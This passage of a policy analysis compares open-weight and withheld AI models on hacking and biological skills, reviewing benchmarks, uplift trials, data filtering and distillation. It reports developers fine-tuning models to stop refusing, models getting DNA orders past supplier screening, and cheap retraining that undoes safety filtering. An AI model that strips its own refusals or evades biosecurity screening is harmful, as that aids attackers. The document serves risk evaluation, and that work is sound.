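CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 in the same month. It concluded that the model probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release and was about level with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI found the same match on its short tasks. This match implies a lag of about four months. The two agencies used largely different tests, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. Fasano and colleagues describe a September assessment in which CAISI found that GLM-5.3 had overtaken GLM-5.2.

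CAISI used ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, a collection of 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges. In each challenge, a player must break into a small practice system to retrieve hidden text.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive, though the difference could be due to chance. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on ExploitBench. An open model as strong as GPT-5.5 could therefore have counted as a match for Mythos Preview under a rule based on CTF-Archive alone.

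To combine such results, CAISI uses the same form of item response theory as for its general index, but fits it separately to hacking tests. It includes two older sets, Cybench and CVE-Bench, so that it can place earlier models on the scale. The result is a capability score from which anyone can work out relative odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance means odds of three to one. As on the general scale, 400 points correspond to a factor of ten, so the stronger model's odds on any task are

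10^(gap / 400)

times the weaker model's. A lead of 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8, and a lead of 200 points multiplies them by 3.2.

The percentages in the table can be roughly converted into points. On CTF-Archive, Mythos Preview's odds were 0.656 / 0.344 = 1.91 and GLM-5.2's were 0.393 / 0.607 = 0.65, a ratio of 2.9, or about 190 points. On ExploitBench, the ratio is 4.9, or about 280 points. These are not CAISI's own figures, because CAISI fits its scale to results on individual tasks and ExploitBench gives partial credit. Still, they show that the size of the gap depends on the test as well as on the models.

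Odds are useful because a difference in percentage points depends heavily on how hard a task is. If one model has five times another's odds of success, it succeeds 83% of the time on a task the weaker model solves half the time. If the weaker model solves a task 1% of the time, the stronger one solves it 4.8% of the time, and if the weaker model solves it 99% of the time, the stronger one solves it 99.8% of the time. A margin of five percentage points would therefore count the two models as equal on very hard and very easy tasks. An attacker who can try a very hard task many times would still benefit from the fivefold odds.

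### Epoch's cyber index

Epoch AI combines a wider set of tests into a cyber version of its capability index, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. The general index contains almost no hacking tests, so Epoch adds 34. It first estimates the difficulty and slope of all the tests together. Then it holds those values fixed and finds the capability that best fits each model's results on the hacking tests alone. The cyber index uses the same formula and scale as the general one.

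A model needs results on only two hacking benchmarks to get a cyber score, compared with four for the general index. This makes it easier to include a withheld model but leaves some scores very uncertain. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests in that version of the cyber index measured exploit-building, so it is a poor guide to how well models find flaws.

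The index also cannot show whether hacking ability is growing faster than general ability. Epoch rescales the cyber scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general ones, which would hide a steady difference in speed. This is a minor drawback for a parity rule, because comparisons between two models on a given day do not depend on that pace.

Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used the index to estimate the lag in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the main scores and warn that some rest on only a few tests.

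| Model | Weights | Release or announcement | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 157 |
| Mythos Preview | Withheld | April 2026 | 165 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 162 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | August 2026 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | By October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between the best closed models of March and April, which were six to seven months old when Lee and Barry published their estimate. This doesn't mean that the gap had grown since AISI's study, because AISI counted from one model's release to another's, whereas Epoch counted back from October, seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were released. Mythos Preview, the first of the listed models to score above 160, was announced on 7 April. That was a little over six months before Epoch published its estimate on 16 October, but less than five months before the release of GLM-5.3's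 weights on 28 August. The shorter lag is close to AISI's and CAISI's figure of four months for GLM-5.2.

### What the tests leave out

These tests are all easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and models face no penalty for setting off alerts. The builders planted the flaws, so every range has a solution. The attacker also starts inside the network. ExploitBench uses real software with its defenses on, but it gives the model a known flaw and its fix.

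These simplifications clearly affect the absolute scores. A model that completes The Last Ones might fail against a well-defended company, and AISI does not claim that its ranges predict what would happen there. The scores are still informative, however. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. This is strong evidence that an open model can do harm with real software. To assess parity, testers would have to give the withheld model the same task.

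The omissions also distort a comparison between two models if they help one more than the other. If defenders would stop half of each model's attacks, both success rates would halve and their ratio would stay the same. The ratio would change if one model relies more on actions that would get it caught by a real target, such as failing repeatedly. Suppose model A gets past a certain step on 80% of its tries and model B on 40%. If each gets five tries and failures have no consequences, A succeeds almost every time and B succeeds 92% of the time, so they look nearly equal. If the first failure alerts a defender who shuts the attacker out, A succeeds twice as often as B.

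This may favor Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues describe an exploit it wrote for ExploitBench that worked almost every time, although the publicly known exploits for the same flaw depended on luck. They note that a real attacker may get only one attempt. This is a single example from the model's own developer, and GLM-5.3 may be just as reliable. If it is not, tests that allow retries will make open models look closer to Mythos Preview than they are, which could lead a developer to release the weights too early.

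Testers don't need a fully defended network to check whether missing defenders distort the comparison between open and withheld models. They could install ordinary monitoring software on a cyber range, let the attack continue even when it triggers alerts, and record how many alerts each model triggers before it reaches each step. They could also report success on the first try separately from success after retries. If the open and withheld models score similarly on both measures, the missing defenders probably didn't distort the comparison much.

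## Testing biological and chemical skills directly

Every test of biological and chemical skills measures a substitute for the harm, because testers cannot let someone try to make a weapon with a model's help. With software exploits, they can run the exploit to see whether it works. For biology and chemistry, testers use expert question sets, troubleshooting exercises, design tasks on a computer and trials of how much a model helps novices. Each leaves out some things an attacker would need, such as materials and equipment. Two models could score the same on all of these tests and still differ in how much they would help a real attacker.

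Biological and chemical skills matter even if a developer withheld its model for another reason, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because publishing a model's weights makes all of its skills available.

### Question sets and troubleshooting

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biotechnology risks, maintains four question sets that several developers use. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories but leaves out overtly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers general laboratory methods. World-Class Biology consists of written-answer questions that only a handful of specialists could answer.

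All the tests except World-Class Biology show the model between four and ten statements per question. The model scores only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong one. If a question has six statements and the model judges each correctly with probability *q*, its expected score is *q*⁶. By that formula, experts who score 21% on the virology questions judge about 77% of statements correctly, and a model that scores 52% judges about 90% correctly. The strict marking therefore makes the difference in knowledge look larger than it is.

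The questions in troubleshooting tests are closer to what a novice might ask. The tester describes an experiment that has gone wrong, and the model has to work out why. Experts scored 44% on AISI's biology version, and by late 2025 the best models scored a little over 80%. AISI did not report results for open models separately.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published comparison made before an open release. To find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, the OpenAI researchers trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

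The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then gave it a web browser and trained it with reinforcement learning on public and in-house question sets. They also used OpenAI's o3 to insert errors into published laboratory procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

The open comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all without further training. The closed comparison model was a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

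| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and open models | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten know-how | Comparable to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long answers about stages of a biological threat | Within noise of all three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting 52 unpublished procedures | Significantly better than all three | Worse |
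| SecureBio's four question sets, on average | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | Similar |

SecureBio's tests left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which were released after it had finished testing. When gpt-oss had neither the extra training nor a browser, at least one other open-weight model scored about as well on most of the biology tests. The extra training did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability. Every version scored below o3 on hacking, and no model completed any of OpenAI's cyber ranges without hints.

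Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI released the model partly because of these results.

The comparison was uneven because only gpt-oss received extra training, and the researchers acknowledge that this underestimates the other open models. Underestimating gpt-oss would be a more dangerous error, and they may have done that too, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

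Using o3 as the closed model for comparison also made the result look more reassuring. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. But it was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. Performing below o3 is evidence that gpt-oss was under the threshold, but it doesn't show much about how far gpt-oss was from OpenAI's most capable system.

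As with GPT-2, OpenAI set no margin beforehand for its own model, so someone else could call a lead of 3–5 points and a clear win in troubleshooting an advance.

Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could raise the frontier to dangerous levels in small steps. If each of five releases beat the previous best open model by three points, the baseline would rise by 15 points, although every developer could truthfully say it had contributed little. Once published, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for others. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta argues that releasing its Code World Model openly is unlikely to add catastrophic risk because it performs at or below the level of similar open models, including gpt-oss-120b.

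DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max have since replaced the three open comparators. A developer repeating the study now would need to include these and Z.ai's GLM models.

### Open models' scores in 2026

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the widest set of recent scores. The company tested Beam, its first open-weight model, alongside 12 other open models in November. The report's table also includes results for GPT-5.5, a closed model that SecureBio tested in April with OpenAI's external biology filters off.

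| Test | Expert reference | Best open model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | Beam, 61.0% | 64.7% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | 52.0%, on a version with images |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 53.2% |

Open models appear to match closed ones in general laboratory knowledge but seem to be furthest behind in the rarest knowledge. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's next flagship scored about 60% on the molecular biology test, almost the same as Kimi K3, but 68% on World-Class Biology, 20 points ahead of Kimi K3.

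The comparisons are rough because different organizations ran the tests. The virology scores are not comparable at all, since Reflection AI used only the text questions. It also used a version of the pathogen test from July, after SecureBio had tested GPT-5.5, and had three open models grade the World-Class Biology answers. Those differences could explain a gap of a few points, but probably not a gap of 20.

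Refusals can also hide a closed model's ability. GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the World-Class Biology questions and scored 56.2% on the rest. If testers counted the refusals as wrong answers, its score would fall to about 47%, and Kimi K3 would appear to have matched it. On the pathogen test, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, so its raw score would be almost useless as a measure of its knowledge.

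The government assessments don't show how far open models lag behind closed ones in biological and chemical skills. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models tested, but CAISI didn't measure whether the answers were correct. AISI's July comparison of open and closed models covers hacking rather than biology or chemistry.

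Tasks that require software tools give mixed results. In one of SecureBio's tests, models design DNA fragments that fit together into a longer sequence. Of Reflection AI's 13 open models, 11 solved all ten examples at least once in three attempts, so the task is now too easy to distinguish between them. Another test measures whether a model can get a DNA order past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. Kimi K3 led the open models with an average score of 46.2%. Beam averaged 27.9%, but scored 51.6% when Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each example. An attacker benefits from the higher figure only if they can tell which attempt is best.

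SecureBio ran a similar screening test on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals. The model evaded a commercial system on the large majority of attempts, though its approach would be inconvenient in practice. The launch version refused the task, so an evaluator with access only to that version would have learned nothing about the model's skill.

There is much less evidence on chemistry. Reflection AI used WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to chemical weapons. GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, GLM-5.2 77.5%, Kimi K3 77.0% and Beam 62.4%, while guessing would score 25%. The questions leave out the most sensitive material, and developers can train on them, as OpenAI did in its gpt-oss study, so a match on this test alone would be weak evidence that open-weight models have caught up in chemistry.

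### Trials with novices

A model that answers expert questions well may not help a beginner, who doesn't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Uplift trials directly measure how much a model helps by comparing people who have it with people who don't.

Models help novices substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants who could use models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. AISI similarly found that novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure.

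The benefit was much smaller in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without models for eight weeks. The tasks together simulated producing a virus, but used harmless materials. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them. 69% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, but chance could explain the difference. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

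The trial could have missed a real benefit to novices, because so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested were all closed and date from mid-2025.

The two trials suggest that models' scores on computer-based tests overstate how much they help in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so a beginner may get much less out of a model than its test score implies. If beginners are limited by their ability to use a model, a stronger withheld model might give them little extra help. Trained biologists could benefit more, but neither trial tested them.

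Comparing two models with such a trial would take far more people. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with an open model and 10% with the withheld one. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Reflection AI compared two open models, but with only 20 novices. It asked them to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and they did no laboratory work. The ten who used Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 points and the ten who used Beam averaged 0.4. Most people in both groups scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user earned about 85% of that group's points.

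Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The trial cannot support that conclusion because every participant used a model, leaving no internet-only group for comparison. The trial was also too small. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%. The result is at most weak evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3.

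### Filtering hazardous text from training data

An open model can match a withheld one in general ability and still be weaker in biology if its developer removed hazardous text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested such filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using language models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two terms linked to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining data. In another version, a small model checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics but did as well as the unfiltered model elsewhere.

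The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models with other built-in defenses. But they could still use hazardous information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool retrieved it. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training and retrieval together.

Withstanding 10,000 steps offers limited protection, because Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that training of this length costs about $50. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, on the same amount of text would take about 5.4 times as much computing and cost roughly $270. The attacker would also have to collect suitable text and know how to train the model, which may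 be harder than paying for the computing.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same weakness in models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting properties of viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The loss was greater in larger models. Training on the missing sequences restored the skill for about $80 or less, even in the largest model, which had three billion parameters.

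Light filtering may achieve very little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it filtered out hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) concludes that filtering alone is not enough, based on tests of Evo 2, an open model for biology.

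Testers should therefore score both the filtered open model and the withheld model from memory, with a search tool, and after further training on the missing subject. If the open model catches up only after further training, it can replace the withheld model only for attackers who could do that training themselves.

### What a match can support

All 13 open models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, and SecureBio reports that leading models in general have passed its expert scores. Developers can therefore no longer argue that a model is safe because experts outscore it. The question sets can still rank models, because the best scores are well below 100%, but the scores are often too close for the ranking to mean much. Five open models scored within one percentage point of one another on the pathogen test, where one question is worth one point.

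Comparing open models with a withheld one becomes more attractive as developers lose the ability to rule out danger directly. Zhang notes that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. Equal scores for two such models don't make either one safe, nor do they show that the models would help equally in a laboratory. Nobody has measured laboratory help for an open and a closed model side by side.

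If open models tied with the withheld model on the harder tests, with refusals removed and equal further training, that would support the limited claim that the withheld model gives no better answers or computer-based designs than attackers can already get. That may be most of what matters for beginners, since hands-on work seems to hold them back more than missing information does. A tie is less reassuring for trained biologists, because SecureBio's experts judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave meaningful help to experts on sensitive tasks, and open models trail most in specialist knowledge.

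A clear gap in scores is easier to interpret than a tie. If GPT-5.6 Sol were the withheld model, its 20-point lead on World-Class Biology would be enough to conclude that open-weight models had not caught up in biology, however close the other scores were.

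## Why equal scores can hide unequal hazardous skills

When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the model's general benchmark results were close to those of the best closed models. In Moonshot's own table, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot acknowledged in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model still trailed GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 overall.

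A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of its hacking skill. They compared it with the U.S. models best at hacking and switched off those models' outer safeguards.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading U.S. models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws it used to run its own code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
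| Full attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was far behind, but it completed the whole simulated attack once. An attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one success, so a low average doesn't make a model harmless.

Comparing these results with the 30 wins over Opus 4.8 exaggerates the mismatch, because Opus 4.8 was not one of the best models at hacking. It scored 38.1% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2, only six points above Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better comparison. Kimi K3 beat it on just over half of Moonshot's benchmarks, but Axios reported that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, where GLM-5.3 got 54.4%. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol were therefore nearly level on Moonshot's table but more than 20 points apart at building exploits, though their ExploitBench scores came from different testers.

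### What averages leave out

Two models can have the same average because one model's strengths cancel its weaknesses. Suppose an index averages ten tests, one of which covers hacking. An open model that leads by 3 points on the other nine tests and trails by 27 on hacking will have the same average as the withheld model.

If the index has no hacking test, a weakness in hacking doesn't affect the score. scaling01 found no tests of hacking, biology or chemistry in Moonshot's launch table, and 24 of the 35 benchmarks covered vision or work as an agent. Moonshot AI's later model card, *Kimi K3*, has 45 rows, and Kimi K3 leads Opus 4.8 on 43 of them. The card still includes no dedicated hacking benchmark, so the longer list of wins is no better evidence about hacking.

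General indexes can also give different lags for the same model. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's index, but four to five months behind on a preliminary calculation of ECI. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the first index. The ECI calculation included research-level mathematics, where Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. If the measured lag depends this much on which harmless skills an index covers, it is a poor estimate of the lag in a hazardous skill the index leaves out.

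Safeguards can also lower closed models' general scores, which makes open models look closer than they are. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming projects, Kimi K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35. Moonshot disclosed in its notes that Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. On Moonshot's in-house programming test, which includes some security tasks, Fable 5 fell back or refused on 14 of 80 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.

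### Training for the tests

Developers have good commercial reasons to improve the skills that customers see on leaderboards. scaling01 notes that the skills in Artificial Analysis's index are very visible and well suited to reinforcement learning. Since around autumn 2025, leading Chinese developers have improved faster on that index than American ones, despite having less computing power. scaling01's possible explanations include training for the tests, distillation, the relative ease of following another developer's lead, and luck.

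This kind of training need not involve cheating or leaked questions. A model that practices thousands of programming tasks may really become a better programmer, but its ability to build exploits may improve much less because the training didn't reward that. In *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggests that open models can look strong but "sometimes lack a bit of the generalization magic juice" of closed ones. He was commenting on AISI's finding that open models lagged further on cyber ranges than on short tasks. His remark also fits Kimi K3's results, but it doesn't explain the pattern, and his company sells closed models.

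### Gaps in distilled data

Distillation could separate general and hazardous skill without anyone intending it, because a closed model's safeguards leave few good answers about hacking to copy.

Michael Kratsios, the U.S. president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's results may be due to Moonshot training it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. In this explanation, the government testers measured skills that Moonshot could hardly have copied through public access, because they had switched off the U.S. models' safeguards.

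This remains a hypothesis. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3, so Moonshot had little time to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, though it could have used older Claude models. Kimi K3's results also fit the explanation imperfectly. It trailed in research-level mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to block, and it did well on several biology tests, although Fable 5's safeguards cover sensitive biology. A simpler explanation is that Moonshot concentrated on programming and office work and gave hacking little attention.

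If other open models were distilled, they show that distillation does not always leave this gap. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) cites the hacking skill of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample to the claim that distilled models are always inferior. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Yet Graphistry and another security company, Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading U.S. models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Nobody has shown how much either model owes to distillation, so these cases weaken the hypothesis but don't refute it.

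Researchers could test whether distillation explains the gap by comparing Kimi K3 with Claude on two sets of equally difficult programming tasks, one that Claude's safeguards block and one that they allow. If distillation is the cause, Kimi K3 should trail much further on the blocked tasks. But it could also trail further there because Moonshot simply neglected security.

### How long tasks magnify small differences

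A test of the right skill can still hide a gap between models if it is too easy. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. CyberGym is nearly saturated, so a few vague or faulty tasks can determine how the models rank.

Small differences between models that score near the top of a test become larger differences in how often they complete a long attack. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, a model completes the attack with probability *p*^*n*.

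| Steps in a row | Finishes at 95% per step | Finishes at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 32 | 19% | 72% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

The two models are four points apart on single steps, which many people would call a match. Over the 32 steps of The Last Ones, the stronger model finishes almost four times as often. Half the time, the weaker model can complete a chain of about 13 steps, while the stronger one can complete about 69.

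Long tests can also detect such a gap in fewer attempts. By the standard sample-size formula, testers would need about 280 attempts per model at single steps to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 95% and 99%. Roughly ten runs of the full chain per model would give them the same chance, though each run takes far more computing.

In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, which corresponds to about 95.8% reliability per step under the same formula. The leading models reached step 28.5, which corresponds to about 99.3%. On a test of single steps, Kimi K3 would therefore have scored only 3.5 percentage points lower than the leading models, although it failed six times as often per step.

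Those rates also predict that Kimi K3 should finish the range 25% of the time and the leading models 80% of the time. The observed rates were 10% for Kimi K3 and 60–70% for the two best closed models. With ten attempts per model, chance could explain the shortfall, but it could also mean that the steps are not equally hard. Suppose that every run of Kimi K3 reaches step 15, that only one in ten gets past the next step, and that nothing afterward causes trouble. The average would then be

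0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 32 = 16.7,

which fits the results at least as well.

If Kimi K3 is slightly unreliable at every step, it will improve gradually. If a single step holds it back, a little more training or one useful hint could let it finish nearly every time, so it may be much closer to the leading models in skill than in average score. Testers could distinguish the two cases by publishing where each run stopped.

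Independence can fail in other ways too. A model can often retry a step, and if each retry has a fresh chance of success, two tries per step raise the 95% model's chance of finishing from 19% to 92%. The 99% model would almost always finish, so most of the gap would disappear. But retries don't help a model that lacks the knowledge a step requires and fails the same way every time. Mistakes can also carry over, so a model that loses track of what it has found may fail at several later steps, even if it could do each of them separately.

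Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was technically comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on short tasks. In CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but never finished a scenario, and the closed models did better. Epoch AI lists scores of 16.6% for Opus 4.8 and 29.2% for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2 mainly struggled to sustain long chains of dependent steps, rather than lacking technique. That is plausible, but the model would also score zero if there were just a few steps it could not do.

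### Tests that give away the hard part

In April 2026 the security startup AISLE argued that cheap models could already do much of what Anthropic had showcased with Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the function containing a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, explained how the program used that function, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including an open model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. A subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was much harder. Only gpt-oss-120b recovered the full reasoning behind it, and the open model Kimi K2 recovered most of it.

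The models received the vulnerable code directly, and often a hint as well. This spared them much of the work of finding a vulnerability, because an operating system contains millions of lines of code and someone has to decide which functions to examine. Fort acknowledged this and described the results as an upper bound on what the models could do alone. He did not let them use tools or build exploits.

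A model could also have passed the FreeBSD test by calling everything vulnerable. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave six of the models the corrected version of the function, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the original test to telling a needle from a single straw. Suppose one function in a thousand has a serious flaw, and a model flags that one along with two-thirds of the others. Its user would get 666 false alarms for one real discovery. The false-alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary code, because a corrected function closely resembles the flawed one, but even a much lower rate would make the real flaw hard to find among the false alarms.

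*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, measured how much models' success depended on the code they were given. It tested three closed models and two that Semgrep classed as open-source, with eight attempts each. When the models had to search the whole file, GPT-5.4 correctly named the FreeBSD flaw and part of its cause as its main finding in two attempts, and no other model did so. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each succeeded in all eight attempts and Qwen 3.6 Plus in six. Narrowing the search made more difference than replacing Qwen with either of the two strongest closed models.

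Semgrep's simple prompt may have understated what the models could do. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6, though not GPT-5.4, reproduced the OpenBSD flaw, which Opus had missed in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. Both models are closed, so the result is weak evidence about open ones, but it shows how much the software around a model can change the outcome.

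*System Over Model*, Fort's reply for AISLE, makes the same point with open models. It describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a program to a cheap model and then asks the model to recheck its findings. Nobody picks out the function beforehand. On the 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw, gpt-oss-120b found the flaw in all three runs and raised no false alarm about it in three runs on the corrected file. The smaller gpt-oss-20b found it in two of three runs and also raised no false alarm about it on the corrected file. Fort then scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code and found several new bugs, at least one of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

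This answers part of the criticism by showing that an open model can find the FreeBSD flaw without a person selecting the function. However, the full scan used GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model, and left hundreds of findings. AISLE closely reviewed only the 30 to 40 most promising. The results also don't include the harder OpenBSD flaw from the first test.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar reran the scanner on about 50 files with two open models. Both missed the FreeBSD flaw in the first run, but repeated runs on the relevant file or finding usually caught it. False alarms were harder to eliminate. Of the 30 findings that Google's Gemma 4 reported in the first run, only one was a real defect, and it was not the FreeBSD flaw. An extra check on whether an attacker could reach the suspect code cut the list to five.

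Mythos Preview appears to produce far fewer false findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside firms reviewed 1,900 of its findings in open-source software and confirmed 1,726, or 91%. This rate is not directly comparable with one in 30, because the software was different and more than 21,000 other findings had no outside review. The difference is still large enough to matter to anyone who has to check the results.

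AISLE is right that parity tests should include good scanning software, because attackers can build or download it too, though it has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells a system that uses widely available models to find software flaws. But its experiments test how well models find flaws, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview partly because it can exploit them. In Anthropic's test on known Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. A fair test would count working exploits as well as confirmed flaws.

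### When a hazardous skill runs ahead

A model can also trail the leaders on general benchmarks but match them in one dangerous skill. Developers can cause this by training that skill directly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai wanted a better programming agent but also deliberately added security data and practice environments. That helps explain why GLM-5.3 scored far higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench despite the same general score.

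The skill can be narrower still. In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) compared how well models find one kind of web flaw that lets a user reach another user's data. The four programs in the test contained 144 confirmed flaws of this kind.

| Model | Share of flaws found | Share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 13.9% | 80.0% |
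| GLM-5.2 | 16.0% | 82.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 24.4% | 76.3% |

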